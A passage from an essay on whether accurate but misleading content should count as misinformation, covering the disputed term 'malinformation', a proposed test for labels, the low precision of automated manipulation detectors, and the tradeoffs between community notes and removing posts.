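Researchers who count misleading true content as misinformation focus on its effects. Someone who refuses a vaccine because of an accurate but one-sided story runs the same risk as someone who refuses it because of an invented one. A definition that requires a false sentence would exclude the first case and show propagandists how to avoid the rules. Consumer law in many countries already treats a seller's misleading omission much like a lie. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) also uses the broader definition. It used a language model to score posts for misinformation based on a list of signs that included missing context.

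Critics reply that every argument leaves something out. A campaigner for a bypass will mention the deaths on the old road, and her opponent will mention the ancient wood in the new road's path. Each could demand a "missing context" label on the other's leaflet. A fact-checker would have to take a position on the bypass to decide which omission matters, and nobody gave fact-checkers that authority. A government or platform that acts on such judgements can suppress true statements because they support an unpopular view.

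Critics make this objection most strongly about the word "malinformation." Hossein Derakhshan, who coined it, gave examples such as intimate pictures published for revenge. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later defined it as information based on fact but used out of context to mislead, harm or manipulate. That definition could cover much of any election campaign, and critics say that in practice the word means inconvenient facts.

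The critics are right about enforcement, but that is no reason for researchers to ignore the effects of accurate stories, since a study can measure how a story changes beliefs without accusing its author of anything. A public label accuses someone, or at least appears to, so it should meet a stricter test. Meta's definition is close to a reasonable test because it requires a specific false claim. Whoever applies the label could also be required to name the missing fact and show that readers draw the false conclusion.

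The two bypass leaflets would pass this test without a label. The *Post* headline with its caption would get one, because there is good evidence that the vaccines reduced deaths. The test works less well for a politician who cites low unemployment as proof of good policy, because economists could argue for years about whether that conclusion is false.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 1% of posts are manipulative, and a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 posts, 100 are manipulative and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right:

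precision = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

Better recall would hardly help, as these variations show:

| Change to the example | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.5% | 65% |
| 10% of posts are manipulative | 67% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% is optimistic for this task. RADAR, the program that debates political claims, labeled a third of the true ones half-true.

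Human review would remove many of the errors. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 10% of the wrong ones, 81 correct and about 50 wrong flags would remain, so 62% of the remaining flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because a post that the program misclassifies may mislead reviewers for the same reason.

If the platform removed everything the detector flagged, it would delete 495 honest posts to stop 90 manipulative ones. Even with reviewers, it would delete about 50 honest posts. Other users couldn't judge whether the deletions were right, because they would no longer see the posts.

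The same errors do much less harm when a platform adds context. A "no link found" note under the *Tribune* story would do little damage even if no reader had blamed the vaccine. The note only has to be accurate and relevant, which other people can check without deciding whether the author meant to manipulate anyone.

Notes have drawbacks. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which fact-checks and similar measures reduced belief in false information but made accurate information seem less credible. In another experiment, labels on some false headlines made unlabelled headlines seem more accurate, an effect that would make any manipulative post the detector missed more believable. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that displayed notes increased anger in replies by 13%.

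Notes may also come too late. In research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues, a displayed note cut reposts by nearly half, but by then a typical post had already reached 80% of its audience. If reposts are spread in proportion to the audience, the note would prevent only about 10% of them. Faster notes might prevent more. Indicator describes a French study of 944 false or misleading narratives in which fact-checks reduced reach on Facebook. Part of that reduction may have come from users' own choices rather than Meta's penalties, which suggests that information can slow a misleading post even when the platform doesn't hide it.

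Delay is the best argument for stronger measures. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board accepts that notes could benefit free expression but doubts that so few notes, published so late, can do much about harmful misinformation. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and an accurate post can occasionally be that dangerous. During a wildfire, people might keep sharing a morning report that the main road out of town is closed after police reopen it at noon. A note 26 hours later would be useless. Removing the post would stop it from spreading, but people who had already seen it would still think the road was closed, so the platform would also have to send them the update.
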